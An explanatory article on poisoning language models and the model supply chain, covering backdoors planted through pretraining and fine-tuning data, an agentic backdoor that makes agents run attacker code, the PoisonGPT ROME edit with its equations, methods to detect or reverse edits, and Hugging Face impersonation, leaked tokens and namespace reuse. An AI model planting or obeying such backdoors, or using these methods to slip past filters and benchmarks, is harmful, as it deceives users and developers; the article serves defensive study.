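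Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks this way on models with roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data. Three still had a measurable effect at the end. One used a trigger that made models write gibberish, in some cases in response to every prompt. Another used a trigger that made them repeat the text they had been given, which could expose confidential instructions. The third used no trigger and biased models towards chosen products or false claims, such as California being larger than Texas. The gibberish attack persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

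Only the attack meant to make models obey harmful requests failed. The trigger often made their answers incoherent, but a safety classifier detected no consistent rise in harmful answers. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, found in their 2024 work on "sleeper agents" that safety training did not remove backdoors, but they had planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model on large amounts of malicious data.

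Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which almost eliminated the backdoor's switch to German. They had planted the same backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning it, and training that model on 100 such question-answer pairs cut the attack's success to below 30%.

These examples corrected the behaviour that the attacker planted. Developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack failed. But they have no particular reason to train a model not to write gibberish after a trigger word they don't know about.

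Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that makes an AI agent download a program from the attacker and run it on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. This later training included both usual steps, plus practice on automatically scored computer tasks.

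How often the attack worked depended heavily on the trigger. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, and in about half of single attempts. With the rare characters, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

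Hu and colleagues also cite the 250-document study as evidence that poison survives later training. Souly and colleagues, who ran that study, do not claim this, and write that they did not assess survival under realistic conditions.

### Poisoned fine-tuning datasets

An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data acts on a finished model and needs far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a published model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. The datasets held between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. The team fitted an equation to the results,

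*success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)*,

in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and the size of the dataset matters less and less. For a success rate of 80%, the equation gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Multiplying the data by a hundred adds about four. The researchers warn that many equations would fit these measurements, so it would be unwise to extend this one to much larger datasets.

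They also used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, raised the number of poisoned examples needed in a dataset of 1,000 from 20 to 90.

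*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a sharp threshold in LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The backdoor's success rate was 1.7% with ten poisoned examples, the same as with none, and 100% with 25. Accuracy on clean inputs was 95.7% both with 25 poisoned examples and with none. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the threshold could be different in another.

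Ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor in the poisoned Llama either. Souly and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, with one fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples. Both scored worse than the original model on three standard tests, but the poisoned model did better than the clean one on all three, possibly because its training data was more varied.

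Clean data can still help if it comes after the poison. When the team put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the success rate fell to nearly zero. Mixing clean data in with the poison is less reliable. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. Its experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls, so they do not show how common the effect is.

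### Whether harmful behaviour needs more data

The main experiment in the 250-document study only made models produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data, and that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic itself says that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make models write unsafe code or bypass safety rules.

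The experiments with German show that the pattern is not limited to gibberish, and the Llama experiments extend it to harmful requests, though only in fine-tuning. For harmful behaviour planted in pre-training, the objection looks right so far. Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for their rare-character trigger from about 500,000 documents to 2,500. The share of prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts then fell from 20% to 1.4%. Even the reduced set had ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiment, though they were shorter and the total amount of text was similar.

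The attack could be easier than this suggests, for two reasons. Hu and colleagues did not repeat the test with the file-path trigger, which had worked far better at 0.1%. Larger models may also be more vulnerable. With that trigger and 0.1% poison, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a model with 72 billion parameters picked up backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. But Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only in the attack that repeats prompts, so the trend may depend on which behaviour the attack plants.

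### Getting past filters and into the training set

Developers also filter their data. A filter that rejects improbable text might well catch the gibberish documents, but it would have little basis for rejecting poison written in fluent prose. Zhang and colleagues expect documents that promote a product or a false fact to pass most filters. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like routine technical notes. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested defences for fine-tuning data. The strongest, rewording the examples, still left an average attack success rate of 36%, compared with 0.25% for models trained on clean data.

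Getting the documents into the training set at all may be harder. Anthropic argues that this was always the attacker's main difficulty, and that learning that 250 documents suffice therefore helps attackers only a little. It says that someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer. That is plausible, but the study did not test whether one very long page works as well as 250 separate documents.

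A developer's crawler may never visit a planted page, or the developer's filters may discard it. If one planted page in 50 reached the training set, an attacker who needed 250 there would have to publish 12,500. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much planted text gets through. The paper applies it to text that attackers post through public discussion features on other people's websites, and concludes that this is a feasible way to poison training data.

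Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of OLMo's pre-training data through Wikipedia alone. They multiplied Wikipedia's share of that data by 6.5%, the share of Wikipedia that Carlini and colleagues estimated an attacker could alter. A real attacker would alter much less, but that may still be enough for a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents.

### What a published fine-tuning dataset offers an attacker

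An attacker faces much less of this uncertainty with a fine-tuning dataset on a hub. Someone who downloads the dataset usually trains on most or all of it, so an attacker who puts 90 poisoned examples in it can expect nearly all of them to reach the model. On the web, the attacker has to guess how many pages a crawler will collect and cannot know which developer will use them.

The attacker also controls both the question and the answer in each example. Zhang and colleagues had to disguise their poisoned documents as chats without knowing what format the finished model would use, but a fine-tuning dataset already contains questions and answers, and the victim's software puts them into the right format. Because many people fine-tune the same few published models, the attacker can test the poison on one of them and adjust it before uploading it.

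The poison also arrives late in training, which leaves fewer later steps that might remove it. It can be a small part of the victim's data, because developers often combine several public datasets. Hu and colleagues built the clean fine-tuning data for their agents from six datasets, including 12,000 examples from a set of programming questions and 9,500 from No Robots, a general set. Nothing suggests that either is poisoned. But if an attacker had poisoned 90 of the 12,000 programming examples, those 90 would have made up 0.75% of them and about 0.06% of the combined data. On the evidence from Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo, the extra clean examples would have given little protection.

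A published dataset has two drawbacks for the attacker. It reaches only the people who choose it, whereas a poisoned web page can end up in a model that millions use. It is also small enough for a careful team to read much of it, and Zhang and colleagues note that companies often check their own private fine-tuning data by hand. The attacker therefore needs users who trust the dataset enough to skip that check, as they may if the account carries the name of a respected laboratory.

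## PoisonGPT: an altered model under a misspelt name

In 2023 the company Mithril Security published an altered language model, PoisonGPT, on Hugging Face from an account named after EleutherAI, a respected open-source research lab, but with one letter missing. PoisonGPT was a version of GPT-J-6B, EleutherAI's free model with six billion parameters. It behaved like the original on most questions but named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. In *PoisonGPT*, the company's account of the exercise, Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that downloads the model for a history chatbot and passes the false answer on to its students.

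### The edit and the borrowed name

Huynh and Hardouin divide the attack into two steps, altering the model and impersonating a well-known provider, and they mark the second "(Optional)". To impersonate EleutherAI, they opened an account called EleuterAI, without the "h", and uploaded the altered model there. They admit that this part is easy to defend against. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real account, so anyone who spelt the name correctly still got the real model.

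The second step is optional because people may trust a model for other reasons, and the edit is equally hard to see under any name. Huynh and Hardouin suggest that a government or a large organization could spend enough to put a poisoned model at the top of Hugging Face's public leaderboard, where people would download it for its scores. That would cost far more than dropping a letter from a name, and Mithril did not try it. For an attacker with little money and no reputation, imitating a known name is still the obvious choice.

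MITRE ATLAS, which lists the case as AML.CS0019, also separates the two steps. It files the edit under "Poison AI Model" and the upload under the publishing of poisoned models. One of the harms it lists is that people who get wrong answers may lose trust in the original model's creators, who had nothing to do with the altered copy. This harm depends partly on the false name.

### How Rank-One Model Editing works

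Mithril made the change with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study where language models store facts. They first had GPT-2 XL complete 1,000 statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct ending is "Seattle". They then added noise to the words that name the subject, which usually made the right answer much less likely. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to see which states brought the answer back. Some of the most important states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and most of their effect came from a part of each layer called the feed-forward network.

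Meng and colleagues treat a matrix W in that network as a kind of lookup table. A vector k, the key, represents the subject. Multiplying it by W gives another vector v, the value, which carries what the model recalls about the subject:

*v = Wk*.

To change a fact, ROME needs a key k∗ for the subject and a value v∗ for the new answer. It gets k∗ by averaging the network's activity over short texts that end with the subject. For v∗, it searches for a vector that makes the new answer likely while barely changing how the model describes the subject in general. In PoisonGPT, the subject was the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" and the new answer was Yuri Gagarin.

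Many matrices would turn k∗ into v∗, and ROME chooses the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least. Suppose the columns of K are the existing keys and the columns of V are their values. The matrix C = KKᵀ is the uncentred covariance of the keys ("uncentred" because the calculation does not subtract their average first). It describes which keys ordinary text tends to produce, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. They assume that W already minimizes the squared error between WK and V, which means that WC = VKᵀ. Minimizing the same error under the condition that W'k∗ = v∗ gives W'C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the edit,

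*W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ*, with *Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)*.

To check that the new matrix does what the attacker wants, multiply it by k∗:

*W'k∗ = Wk∗ + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗*.

The product (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗ is a single number equal to the denominator of Λ, so the two cancel, which leaves Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗) = v∗.

A two-dimensional example shows how the edit affects other keys. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key maps to itself, and let k∗ = (1,0) and v∗ = (0,1). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1,1). The edit adds a matrix with rows (−1,0) and (1,0) to W, so W' has rows (0,0) and (1,1). The key (1,0) now maps to (0,1), as intended, and (0,1) still maps to itself.

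The key (1,1), however, used to map to itself and now maps to (0,2). In general, the edit changes the output for any key k by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk, which measures the overlap between k and the edited key k∗. The keys of related subjects probably overlap, so editing one fact can also change related facts.

"Rank-one" refers to the added matrix, which is a single column multiplied by a single row. The edit can slightly change nearly every number in W, but W belongs to only one of GPT-J's 28 layers.

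### Why the benchmark missed the false fact

Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and the altered model on the ToxiGen benchmark and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They conclude that if a hub screened uploads with this kind of benchmark, PoisonGPT would pass whenever the original did.

This is true, but ToxiGen was an odd choice of test. *ToxiGen* (2022) describes a collection of more than 274,000 toxic and harmless sentences about 13 minority groups, which was made for work on detecting hate speech and has nothing to do with the Moon landing. The small difference shows that the edit did not noticeably harm the model's handling of hate speech, but a model with a dozen false facts about space travel might have done just as well.

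A history test would probably also have missed the edit. If an edit changes the answers to m of a benchmark's N questions, the average score can move by at most m/N. One question about the Moon landing among 1,000 is worth 0.1 percentage points. For a model that gets about half the answers right, the choice of questions alone typically shifts the score by about 1.6 points. A hub that rejected every model with a slightly low score would mostly reject models that nobody had tampered with. The hub could add more questions about space travel, but the attacker can read a public benchmark and choose a fact that it leaves out.

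Meng and colleagues had already measured damage that an average score can hide. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to accept new facts, and its accuracy on unrelated ones fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. They also tested this kind of fine-tuning on neighbouring facts, which are about similar subjects and have the same original answer. The proportion of these questions on which the model still preferred the true answer to the false one fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

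ROME does much less damage of this kind, though it does some. On GPT-J, the model that Mithril used, 99.9% of edits made the false answer more likely than the true one, or 99.1% when the question was reworded. The score on neighbouring facts, which for the Moon landing would be facts like who commanded Apollo 11, fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Huynh and Hardouin's claim that the edit leaves other facts unaffected is therefore too strong, at least for ROME edits in general.

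*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes the neighbour test harder to pass by placing the edited statement before each question. This shows whether merely mentioning the false fact shifts the model's other answers towards it. Both versions of the test require the tester to know which fact was edited, and a company that downloads a stranger's model does not know this.

### What happened to the upload

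PoisonGPT had a little over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Its page had warned visitors that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the backdoor, and that it was "highly unlikely" that anyone had left out the "h" by accident. The exercise is evidence that someone could publish an altered model under a misspelt name, but not that the name fooled anybody. A single staged upload also cannot show how often attackers register misspelt names.

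The false account's *gpt-j-6B* page on Hugging Face now carries a notice that the repository broke the site's terms of service and content guidelines. Huynh and Hardouin write that the site disabled the repository because they had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but had not mentioned that it was coming. Because the takedown followed a public admission, it is weak evidence that the site could have found the edit by itself.

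The altered model is also available under the company's own name, as Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* (2023), whose commit history dates the upload to 2 July 2023. More than two years later, the page was still online, and Hugging Face's file scan marked the first of its weight files "Safe". The file is a pickle, and the scan lists three functions it imports, all ordinary ones for rebuilding weights. The label is reasonable as a judgement about hostile code, but a user who took it to cover the model's answers would be badly misled.

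Mithril also had a commercial interest, and Vice called the exercise a "promotional stunt". The company was advertising AICert, a tool meant to prove cryptographically which data and code had produced a model. Huynh and Hardouin argue that nobody can verify this by retraining the model, because random variation in hardware and software leads to different weights and large models cost too much to train twice. That is a fair argument for tracing how a model was made, but catching PoisonGPT required much less. The original was on the same site, and comparing the two files' hashes would have shown that they differed. Model signing, which ties the files to the holder of a key, could also have exposed the false publisher.

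Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Vice that Mithril's framing served as an advertisement, but she agreed that the best available ways of examining a model can miss important parts of its behaviour.

### Side effects of editing a model

Later studies using better tests than ToxiGen support Mithril's claim about benchmarks. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) found that a single edit to insert misinformation or bias barely changed scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Scores were also similar after a harmful edit and after one that corrected a mistake. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports similarly small changes in two Llama models after sequences of five edits.

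Some edits do ruin the model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that a single ROME edit could make a model collapse and stop producing usable text. This happened in all three models tested, mostly when the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced the problem partly to ROME's official code, which used two kinds of key in the update. The cancellation that gives W'k∗ = v∗ works only if k∗ is the same throughout. The other cause was that these models represent the first token of a text unusually. The study also found a simple fix, so a defender cannot rely on a collapse to reveal an edit.

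Even a successful edit tends to leave related facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues note that ROME works in one direction, so an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that the leading methods often failed to update facts that should change along with the edited one. A model edited to name Gagarin as the first man on the Moon might still say that the first man on the Moon was American.

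The old fact may still be in the weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT, a related method that can edit many facts at once. They trained a single mask that selects a small set of the edited weights, and it reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and over 70% of others. They conclude that the edits suppress the original knowledge without overwriting it, which would also explain why related facts stay the same.

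Attackers can use model editing to plant backdoors as well as false facts. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of model editing, describes a method that needs as few as 15 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor activated by a trigger. The backdoor survives later fine-tuning, so a company may not remove it by adapting the model to its own data.

### Finding an edit in the weights

Researchers have had more success looking inside the model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a classifier to separate edited from unedited facts, using the model's internal states and the probabilities it gives to possible next words. ROME tends to make a model unusually confident of the new answer, which helps the classifier. For ROME edits to GPT-J, the classifier reached F1 scores of 98.0 and 90.7 out of 100 on two sets of facts. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with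 the share of edits found.

This is of limited use for screening a downloaded model, because the user has to supply the facts to check and know which editing method the attacker used. There would also be many false alarms. If about half the test facts were edited, the better of the two results implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At that rate, someone who checked 10,000 facts to find one false one would get about 140 false alarms. Edits by another method, MEND, were harder to detect, with F1 scores on GPT-J of 81.4 and 59.4.

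Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, describe a method that needs no list of suspect facts. They made 600 edited versions of one matrix and trained the other weights in the same layer until the model could output the false answer from the edited matrix alone. On new edits to GPT-J, it output the correct false answer 97.6% of the time. For PoisonGPT, such a method would ideally return "Yuri Gagarin" without a prompt about the Moon.

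They also found a way to undo edits without knowing what the edits were. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each a column multiplied by a row, and a standard calculation ranks these pieces by size. A ROME edit is a large piece of this kind, so most of it tends to end up among the top-ranked pieces. The researchers deleted the largest pieces and checked whether the model returned to its original next word. With 14 pieces removed, GPT-J returned to its original word for 80% of 310 edits and kept the false answer for 2.3%. The table gives the best result for each model.

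| Model | False answer recovered from the weights | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |

Deleting pieces can also help show whether a matrix has been edited. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 pieces and had GPT-J continue 100 unrelated passages each time. An edited model produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.37 for an unedited one. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.84 compared with 1.36. These averages do not show how often the test would misjudge a single model.

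A company may want to keep edits it made itself, such as an update to an outdated fact. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) therefore addresses how to remove chosen edits while leaving the others in place.

All these methods target known ways of editing facts, but an attacker can alter weights in other ways. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) studies backdoors made by reprogramming neurons that a model hardly uses. In its tests, language models acting as auditors each inspected one complete model, without a clean copy, the trigger or any hint about where to look. They could identify edited models, as could a simpler check based on five features of the weights, but all the edited models were variants of just three originals.

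Wider testing can also help. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model planted backdoors in the weights of three small models without an expert's help, and the altered models passed routine benchmarks. Backdoors built around Yelp reviews had side effects of roughly 9 to 10 percentage points, which appeared only when the researchers tested the models on IMDb film reviews. The paper recommends testing models on several kinds of text, including inputs that resemble possible triggers, and checking where a model came from before relying on its scores.

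## A false company account that employees joined

In 2023 the security researcher Adrian Wood registered accounts on Hugging Face under correctly spelt company names, and employees of those companies asked to join them. PoisonGPT, by contrast, could fool only someone who overlooked a missing letter in the account name. Wood described his experiment on his blog, 5stars217 (2023), and in *anyways*, the slides for a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON. MITRE ATLAS lists it as "Organization Confusion on Hugging Face" (AML.CS0027).

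### How the employees came to join

Wood's accounts were organizations, which on Hugging Face are shared accounts whose members work on the same repositories. Any user can create one under any name that isn't taken, whatever the domain of their email address. Wood chose companies that had no account on the site because he expected their names to make his own harmful models look trustworthy. Engineers from one company after another found the accounts and asked to join, which he had not expected.

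An attacker does not have to wait for such requests, because the owner of an organization can invite anyone by email, as Wood points out in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), a follow-up on the same blog. Hugging Face sends the invitation, so it looks more official than a message from a stranger's Gmail address. Wood calls false organizations the "single most effective" way he has found to get malicious models in front of people. This is one experienced attacker's opinion, and he does not report how many companies he imitated or how many employees joined. He was also trying several other techniques on the same targets, so nobody can work out a success rate from his account.

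### What the account's owner could do

The owner of an organization can read and replace every model that members upload to it, including private ones. Suppose an employee of a bank uploads a private model that assesses loan applications, and colleagues write scripts that download it by name. The attacker, as owner, adds hidden code to the model and uploads it again under the same name. The next time the scripts run, they download the altered version. If the model is in a format that can run code when loaded, the attacker can now run programs on the colleagues' computers, which may hold the bank's customer records.

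Wood's implant was a remote-control program that started when someone trained or ran the model, while the model itself went on working normally.

ATLAS divides the case into sixteen steps. It records some as things Wood did and others only as things an attacker could have done. The table combines a few of the steps.

| Step | Status in ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Registering an unverified organization in a company's name | Carried out |
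| Employees find the organization and join it | Carried out |
| Employees upload private models, which the researcher can read and change | Carried out |
| Stealing those models | Possible |
| Adding the implant to a model and uploading it again | Carried out |
| The implant runs when a later user loads the model | Expected result |
| Searching the victim's system for passwords and access keys | Carried out |
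| Sending those keys to the attacker | Possible |
| Searching the victim's system for other models | Possible |
| Planting false facts in a Llama 2 model with an editing tool | Demonstrated |
| Financial or reputational harm from false answers | Possible |

Wood does not clearly describe these steps as a single attack on one company. He implies that he altered models that employees had uploaded, but he does not trace any one of them from upload to use. His edit to Llama 2, which made it name Sydney as the capital of Australia, was a demonstration.

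His code ran inside at least one company, where a security team noticed it. The investigator wrote that the behaviour "may be expected due to machine learning training" and suggested asking the user to confirm this. The inquiry went no further. Wood says that scanning the file with an ordinary malware service would have identified it. He does not say whether the code arrived through a false organization or another of his techniques. The episode is therefore better evidence that security teams misread activity on machine-learning systems than that the whole sequence in ATLAS worked.

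### Why a false organization differs from a misspelt name

An attacker who uses a misspelt name has to offer a model that strangers want and hope they choose it over the original. With a false organization, the victim supplies a model that its employees already know and have built into their work, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to try it. According to Wood, infecting a target is much easier when the target already uses the model.

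Checking the spelling of the account name does not help, because the name is the company's own. The company also cannot check its model against a genuine copy elsewhere on the hub, as a user of PoisonGPT could have done. It would need to have kept its own copy or pinned its scripts to the version its employee uploaded. If the repository is private, outsiders cannot notice a problem and report it.

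Unlike a misspelt name, a false organization also lets the attacker see the company's unpublished work. Employees who use the organization as intended will keep uploading new models as they finish them, and the attacker gets each one even if they never alter a file.

### Taking over a real account

An attacker who can upload to a company's real account does not need a false one. Programs log in to Hugging Face with access tokens, long strings used instead of passwords, and programmers sometimes leave these in code they publish. In *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (2023), Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso describes searching GitHub and Hugging Face for such tokens in November 2023. He found 1,681 valid ones, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft.

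Of the 1,681 tokens, 655 (39%) had write permission, but only 77 of those could change an organization's files. The figure of 723 is therefore a better measure of how many organizations were exposed to theft than of how many could have had poisoned files placed in their accounts. Lanyado does not give the second number.

But Lanyado reports that the 77 included the accounts behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, all models with millions of downloads, and that the tokens gave full access to those accounts. To prove it, Lasso created a model repository named "test" in Meta's Llama organization. The tokens also allowed changes to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and gave access to more than ten thousand private models. With one of these tokens, Mithril Security could have uploaded PoisonGPT to EleutherAI's real account.

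A stolen token is more useful to an attacker than a false organization in one respect, because a poisoned file in a real account reaches all of that account's existing users. Checking the publisher's identity does not help, since the name and any badge are genuine. But the company can end the attack by revoking the token. Many of the organizations that Lanyado warned revoked their tokens the same day. A company whose employees have joined a false organization cannot remove the attacker, because the attacker is the administrator.

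Lanyado also found that an older kind of token, which Hugging Face had officially retired, could still download private models from Microsoft and others. Hugging Face fixed this after he reported it. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, since June 2026 automated publishing systems can upload without a stored token, and Enterprise customers can create software accounts with tokens limited to the task at hand. Both changes reduce the number of powerful tokens stored in code. Tokens are still in use, however, and in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published after an incident in July, Hugging Face advised users to replace theirs as a precaution.

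### Claiming the company's name first

Wood's method is simplest when a company has not registered its own name. The company can prevent this use of its name by registering it, even if it does not plan to publish anything.

Recovering a name later is harder. In *How do we report & take down an organization impersonating our org?*, the forum user davidxmle wrote that a former employee had registered their company's name on Hugging Face. The company had to add "-io" to its account name, and searches still showed the other account first. Hugging Face replied with an email address. In another thread, a user complained that someone had registered their organization and was using its logo. A Hugging Face employee said that anyone may create an organization under any name, and suggested opening a second account and getting it verified. Otherwise, the employee said, Hugging Face could ask the holder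 to transfer the name, or the company could write to Hugging Face's legal department.

A September 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains how to report a repository or a comment, but not an organization. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which is of little use when the employees' models are in private repositories.

Registering one name also leaves its variations available. A company called Acme that owns "acme" can't easily stop a stranger from opening "acme-research", and an employee might well believe both are real.

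### How verification works on Hugging Face

Hugging Face can mark an organization's page with a "verified" badge. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* says that an organization with a verified domain name gets the badge when it turns on a particular setting. The setting requires an administrator to approve new users with an email address at that domain before they can join. It is part of the paid Team and Enterprise plans, and Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans* lists the cheapest plan at 20 dollars per user per month.

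Hugging Face staff check the domain by hand. One of them explained this in *Organization Verification* after abdusahmbzuai asked why no confirmation email had arrived. The results are not always consistent. In *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, an employee of a research company with two organizations on the site complains that Hugging Face approved the domain for one and refused it for the other. The employee discovered the refusal by chance in the settings.

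Domain verification probably helps most by giving employees a real account to join. According to an older version of Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*, anyone with a matching email address could join an organization once it had set its domain. An engineer looking for the company's account then finds one they can join, and has less reason to ask a stranger to add them to another.

The badge is weaker as a warning, because people have to notice that it is missing. In Wood's experience, its absence did not change what employees did, and he did not know the badge existed for most of the experiment. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, which found false organizations in the names of Visa, SpaceX and other companies, reports that a program downloading a model gets no sign of whether the publisher is verified. The setting that adds the badge also comes with a paid plan, so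 many honest organizations will not have one.

Wood would prefer Hugging Face to act before an organization is created. He suggests that it could require founders to have an email address at the matching domain, and send invitations in the name of the user who issues them. A strict domain rule would have stopped his accounts, but it would also exclude volunteer projects that have no domain. Changing the invitations would barely inconvenience honest users, but it wouldn't stop employees from joining a false organization they find on their own.

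### Single sign-on and a list of official accounts

Single sign-on lets employees log in to an outside service through their employer's login system. On Hugging Face, whether it keeps them out of a false organization depends on the version. Basic single sign-on, which comes with the Team and Enterprise plans, controls who can enter the company's real organization. Hugging Face states that members "may belong to other organizations", so an employee can still join the attacker's.

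Hugging Face's *Managed SSO* describes a stricter version in which the company controls the whole user account. A managed user cannot join any other organization or contribute to repositories outside the company's own. This blocks the attack, but only for the managed account. Hugging Face tells employees who want to work on outside projects to use a separate, unmanaged account, and they could still join a false organization with that one. Managed single sign-on is available only on the Enterprise Plus plan, whose price the company has to negotiate.

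Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, makes it harder to take over an employee's account with a stolen password. It does not protect against a false organization, because the employee logs in correctly and then gives the organization the files.

A company can also keep an internal list of its official accounts and who runs each one. New staff would see the list before their first upload, and anyone who received an unexpected invitation would know whom to ask. The list takes almost no work to keep and is useful on every hub, including those with no verification. But it helps only if people remember to check it, and Wood's volunteers had not asked anyone who could have told them the account was false.

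Enterprise Plus customers can enforce part of such a list. Hugging Face's *Network Security* says that they can require everyone on the company's network to log in as a member of its organization. They can then block types of content, organizations or repositories, with exceptions for those they trust. A company could in principle block all models except those from listed accounts. But the login requirement depends on the network address, so an engineer who uploads a model from home with a personal account could avoid it. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, because a stranger can register an account name that its first owner has abandoned.

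## Deleted account names registered by someone else

An attacker can sometimes register the name of a deleted account and publish files under it while other people's scripts still contain that name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, demonstrated this on Hugging Face in *Model Namespace Reuse*. Once an owner deletes an account there, any user can register its name.

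The attack resembles buying an expired domain that an image dataset still lists. Existing scripts keep requesting the same name, so the victim doesn't have to misread a name, as with PoisonGPT, or join an organization, as with Wood's accounts.

### What users notice after a deletion or a transfer

Saraf and Balassiano explain the attack with an invented organization, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Medical platforms and open-source projects download it as DentalAI/toothfAIry.

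Suppose DentalAI deletes its account, and its model toothfAIry is deleted with it. Every request for the model then fails with a 404 error. An attacker registers the name DentalAI and uploads an altered model, also called toothfAIry, and tools that still use the old name start working again. The failed downloads give users some warning, but a tool that downloads the model once a month may not run during the gap, and an engineer who sees the error disappear may assume it was a temporary fault.

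Suppose instead that another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry to Dentalligence/toothfAIry, on the website and in the software that scripts use. The tools keep working, so nobody has a reason to update the name. If an attacker then registers DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry, the redirect stops and the old name leads to the attacker's files. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that this version of the attack may draw less suspicion because there is no downtime. It may also be easier to make convincing, since the attacker can download the real model from Dentalligence and upload an altered copy that still finds most cavities.

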